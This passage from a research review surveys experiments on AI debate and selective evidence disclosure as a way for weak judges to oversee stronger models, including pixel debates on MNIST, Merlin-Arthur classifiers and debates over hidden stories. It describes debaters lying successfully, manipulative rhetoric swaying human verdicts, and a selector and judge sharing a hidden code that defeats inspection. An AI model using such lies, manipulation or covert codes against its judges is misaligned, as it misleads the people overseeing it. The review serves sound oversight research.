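Commitment also makes the other rules matter less. Going from two pixels each to three adds 14.7 points if the liar may switch, but only 3.7 if the liar commits. Commitment also shrinks the advantage of moving second from 14 points or more to about 3. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) also found an advantage for the second speaker in sequential debates between language models on moral dilemmas and other subjective questions.

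Random pixels are a weak baseline, however, and the experiment doesn't compare the results with what the whole image supports. Ordinary classifiers that see whole MNIST digits make very few mistakes, so on most of the 11% of images that the honest player lost, a few true pixels probably led the judge away from the answer that was clear from the full image. The experiment also records only who won, and the true digit wins even if the judge scores it only slightly above the false one, so the results don't show how far the judge's belief was from the full-evidence posterior.

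Many of the successful lies claimed that the digit was an 8 or a 9. It was especially easy to pass off a 5 as an 8, or a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues attribute this to the rule against revealing blank pixels. Much of the ink in a 5 could also belong to an 8, and the best proof that the digit is not an 8 is a blank pixel where an 8 would have ink. The rule prevented debaters from revealing that pixel. Letting them reveal more pixels would have been a poor substitute, since they could only have shown more ink.

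Irving and colleagues also built a website where people could debate whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog. Each debater could talk freely but reveal only one pixel. In informal games, the researchers found lying extremely difficult, largely because debaters could make claims about pixels and challenge each other to disprove them. They left formal tests to later work.

### Opposed selectors as a way to explain classifiers

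Some later work uses opposed selectors for a different purpose, to find out what a classifier bases its decisions on. In *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers*, by Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues (2022), a program called Merlin selects part of an image to help a classifier, Arthur, name the right class. Another program, Morgana, selects part of the same image to make Arthur name the wrong one. Arthur sees one selection at a time without knowing which program sent it, and may answer "Don't know". Con can fill in what Pro leaves out, but Morgana can't do this for Merlin because Arthur never sees the two selections together.

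They chose this design because pooling can hide a problem. Suppose each case is a pair of numbers. The pairs (1, 2), (3, 4), (5, 6) and so on belong to one class, and (3, 2), (5, 4), (7, 6) and so on belong to the other. Except at the ends of the list, each number fits one pair from each class, so a single number doesn't indicate the class. Suppose also that Merlin always reveals the smaller number and Arthur always assumes the largest pair that fits. If the pair is (3, 4), Merlin reveals 3, and Arthur correctly chooses (3, 4) over (3, 2). If the pair is (3, 2), Merlin reveals 2, and Arthur correctly chooses (3, 2) over (1, 2). Morgana can only repeat Merlin's number or reveal the other one, which would let Arthur identify the pair with certainty.

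Arthur is always right here, but he learns from Merlin's choice of which numbers to reveal. He is a selection-aware judge who shares a code with one of the advocates. That does no harm if the only aim is the right answer, but someone who inspected the revealed numbers would learn nothing about why Arthur decided as he did. High accuracy in a pooled game is therefore weak evidence that the revealed facts are informative in themselves, unless the judge was fixed beforehand, as in the pixel game.

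An opponent can break such a code if the judge must also avoid being misled when it sees only the opponent's selection. Wäldchen and colleagues trained a classifier, Arthur, on census records to accept only men. Merlin could reveal one attribute of each person and was penalized for revealing sex. When training ignored the opponent, Morgana, Merlin revealed education for men and working hours for women, and Arthur inferred the person's sex from the choice of attribute. Morgana could exploit this by swapping the two. When training required Arthur to resist her, Merlin went back to revealing sex. A heavier penalty stopped him, but Arthur's accuracy then fell to 45%, close to chance. Competition disciplined selection in this case because Morgana could make Arthur err when he trusted a fact that did not prove the person's sex, whereas an opponent in the disclosure game supplies missing facts.

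Wäldchen and colleagues also used pairs of MNIST digits to compare their theoretical guarantee of how informative Merlin's pixels are with direct measurements. The guarantee was close to the measured value for large selections but dropped sharply for very small ones, so protection was again weakest under a tight budget. One reason for the drop is that Arthur tended to give up on one of the two digits when he had few pixels to go on.

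*Free Argumentative Exchanges for Explaining Image Classifiers* (Kori, Rago and Toni, 2025) returns to alternating turns. One agent presents visual features that favour a classifier's top choice, and the other presents features that favour its second choice. Both make the same number of contributions, and the exchange stops once they agree or new features add little. On photographs of animals and human faces, the exchanges reflected the classifier's behaviour more faithfully than conventional explanations did. But the study measured success against the classifier's own output, right or wrong, so the results don't show whether selecting evidence this way brings a judge closer to the truth.

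Other work replaces revealed pixels with descriptions. In *Debating for Better Reasoning* (Adhikari and Lapata, 2025), two models that could see an image debated a question about it before a judge that could read only text. The debates gave better answers than either model alone. But a description can be false as well as selective, so the gain can't be credited to the choice of facts.

### Sentences from a hidden passage

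Experiments with text come even closer to this report's question, because the judge can also be given the full text. In *Finding Generalizable Evidence by Learning to Convince Q&A Models*, Perez, Karamcheti and colleagues (2019) used multiple-choice questions from two sets of English exams, RACE and DREAM, and assigned one agent to each possible answer. Each agent picked the sentence from the passage that would most increase a judge model's confidence in that agent's answer. The agents couldn't write anything of their own, so every piece of evidence was a genuine quotation.

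In one passage, two people discuss how life might change over the next fifty years, and the question is what they are talking about. The options are computers in the future, people's imagination and possible changes in the future. For each option, an agent found a sentence in the passage that made the judge model more than 99% confident that the option was right, although at most one of them could be.

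People were harder to sway, but one-sided selection worked on them too. They chose a given wrong answer to a RACE question 15.8% of the time when they saw no sentences from the passage, and 31.1% of the time after reading one sentence picked by an agent arguing for that answer. Reading a sentence picked by an agent arguing for the right answer raised their accuracy from 52.5% to 74.6%.

Perez and colleagues then showed people the sentences selected by all the competing agents together, an average of 3.3 sentences out of 18.2 on RACE and 2.4 out of 12.2 on DREAM. They tried eight kinds of agent and several neutral ways of selecting a similar amount of text. The table shows how often people answered correctly.

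| What people read | RACE | DREAM |
|---|---|---|
| The whole passage | 82.3% | 93.0% |
| Sentences selected by people | 73.5% | 82.3% |
| Competing agents, best of eight kinds | 73.2% | 83.8% |
| Competing agents, average of eight kinds | 69.8% | 77.8% |
| Sentences most similar to the question | 69.7% | 79.1% |
| The opening sentences | 61.8% | 68.5% |
| No passage | 52.5% | 43.3% |

People who saw only the sentences chosen by competing agents got much of the benefit of reading the passage, but even with the best kind of agent they scored 9 points lower than people who had read everything. The loss seems to come mainly from the small number of sentences shown, with competition roughly cancelling out the agents' bias, because a neutral program that matched sentences to the question did about as well as the average set of competing agents. Each figure rests on only 100 questions, so differences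 of a few points may be noise.

A weak judge can do better with less evidence. Perez and colleagues trained a model on short RACE passages and tested it on long ones. It answered 44.1% of questions correctly from the full passage and up to 50.2% from sentences chosen by competing agents. Random sentences gave 44.7%, so shortening the text alone doesn't explain the gain. A judge that handles long texts badly, unlike the judge in the disclosure game, may gain more from having the key sentences picked out than it loses from what the agents omit.

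In these tests the agents had between three and six turns each, but the paper reports only the best result, so it doesn't show how accuracy changes with the number of turns. Economists may have come closer to testing such a limit. Cao and Sun cite a 2026 paper that combines an experiment with a model of selective disclosure when the capacity to communicate is limited.

### Finding evidence and checking it

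Starting in 2022, researchers had language models and people argue in their own words about stories that the judge couldn't read, or could read only briefly. Most of the researchers used QuALITY, a set of questions about long passages. The debaters could quote the story, so the judge learned its contents through what they chose to bring up.

The early results conflicted. As *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) recounts, Parrish and colleagues found in 2022 that debate didn't make judges more accurate, but a study on the same questions a year later found that it did. The later team pointed to several differences. Its judges couldn't see the story, while those in the earlier study could look at it briefly. The later judges could also question the debaters and decide when to end the debate. These last two differences loosen the limit on how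 much the debaters can say and let the judge ask about something neither side has mentioned. Because they changed together with the judge's access to the story, we can't tell from the comparison how much each one contributed.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* summarises a pattern that had become clearer by 2024. When the passage is hidden from the judge, debate tends to beat *consultancy*, in which a single adviser argues for one answer. This advantage weakens when the judge can read the passage. Some of the benefit therefore comes from retrieval, as debaters bring the judge facts it lacked, and doesn't show that the judge has become better at checking arguments.

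How much debate appears to help also depends on what it is compared with. In many of these studies, the single adviser had to defend an assigned answer even if it was false. This is close to the worst case of one-sided selection, so a second debater has a lot to correct. An adviser who is free to argue for the answer it believes is a harder baseline for debate to beat.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (May 2026) removes both advantages. Its tasks are programming problems and visual logic puzzles. The judge sees the whole problem and the proposed answer, so there is no hidden passage to retrieve facts from. One model proposes an answer it worked out itself, and a critic chooses whether to agree. The main measure is macro-F1, which averages the judge's performance on correct and incorrect answers so that a judge can't score well by approving every answer.

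Adding a critic raised macro-F1 by 7 to 16 points over a single adviser in three of five pairings of debaters and judges, and made no measurable difference in the other two. In the three successful pairings, most of the gain came from the judge approving fewer wrong answers. Its approval rate for them fell by 7.3 to 10 points. The critic in those pairings was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did far less checking with a critic than without one.

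Even when the judge can see all the evidence, a good critic selects what to point out. It might point to an input on which a program fails, or to a square where a puzzle solution breaks the pattern. The judge could have found these facts alone but hadn't. Adding rebuttals brought no measurable improvement over a single critique. That fits the disclosure game, where the benefit of an opponent comes from the findings it reveals. But the benefit also depends on the judge working out what each finding implies, which the game takes for granted. The explanation of why some pairings succeeded remains tentative because there were only five.

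### The same facts, argued differently

Two studies from October 2026 tested human judges on a larger scale. Both tell us more about argument than about selection.

In Liu and colleagues' detective debates, both sides had access to the same facts. The researchers selected favourable facts in advance for each side's opening speech and kept these openings identical in every version of a debate. Only the later speeches differed. In them, one side might use jargon, logical fallacies, extra length or an early claim designed to stick in the reader's mind. Across 369 readers, these techniques shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2).

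The experiment therefore mainly varies how the facts are argued, though the longer speeches also added a supporting reason and the early claims changed where in the argument a piece of information appeared. Extra length had the largest estimated effect, 11.1 points, but the four estimates were too imprecise to rank. The average may overstate what such techniques usually achieve, because Liu and colleagues kept a manipulated debate only if it swayed at least one of six language models and pushed none of them the other way.

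All the readers saw facts that both sides had selected, and no group judged the case from the full story, so we can't tell how many wrong verdicts were due to omissions. One result suggests that the kind of evidence matters. Among the 242 readers who explained their verdict, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. This is only a correlation, and careful readers may both notice physical evidence and judge well. Readers who correctly identified the manipulative side were also less likely to choose it (48% against 63%), but only 30% of readers identified it.

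The second study, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), tested whether debate can correct mistaken beliefs. One model defended a true statement about a little-known scientific or technological development, and a copy of it defended a false one. The study had 507 human participants across five conditions. People who read a debate improved from 41.3% correct to 57.6%. Those who questioned a single adviser, which again had to argue for its assigned statement, went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

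This study doesn't vary which facts the judges see, either. The debaters had no source text and drew on what they already knew, so an omission, a false claim or a persuasive argument could have misled a judge, and the results don't separate these causes. There is also no full body of evidence to compare with. The accuracy of 57.6% is clearly better than the starting point, but more than two in five people still chose the false statement.

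Combining several people's verdicts, with more weight given to confident judges, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting the judges discuss the debate first did not raise it further. Voting can average out individual judges' mistakes, but it cannot make up for a fact that neither side mentioned, because all the judges have read the same debate.

Debate was less dependable with language models as judges. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although the fall could be due to chance. Carro and colleagues also instructed models to start from a true or a false general belief about the topic. After reading the debates, Claude Sonnet 4 moved slightly further toward its starting belief. Its accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% with the true belief and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% with the false one. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy with the false belief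 rose from 3.5% to 20.2%. Two judges who followed Bayes' rule might also disagree if their priors differed, but a model that is nearly always wrong after hearing both sides is giving the evidence very little weight.

This weakness is more serious because researchers usually tell debaters to be selective. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), the instructions tell each debater to prioritize sources that strongly support its side, and warn that it will lose points for unsupported claims and misrepresented evidence. A debater can choose only favorable sources and quote them accurately without breaking either rule, so the opponent has to supply the omitted evidence.

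A judge may not use evidence even when it has been revealed. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) examines model judges that may rule for neither side when the evidence is mixed. In one test, each judge listed the evidence for and against a claim before giving its verdict. When judges wrongly ruled for one side, most had usually listed the evidence against their verdict. Two open-weight models did so less often, in 27 of 58 cases and 13 of 37. When the opposing evidence was on the list, an advocate's failure to reveal it can't have caused the error, and a larger budget for the other side would not have fixed it.
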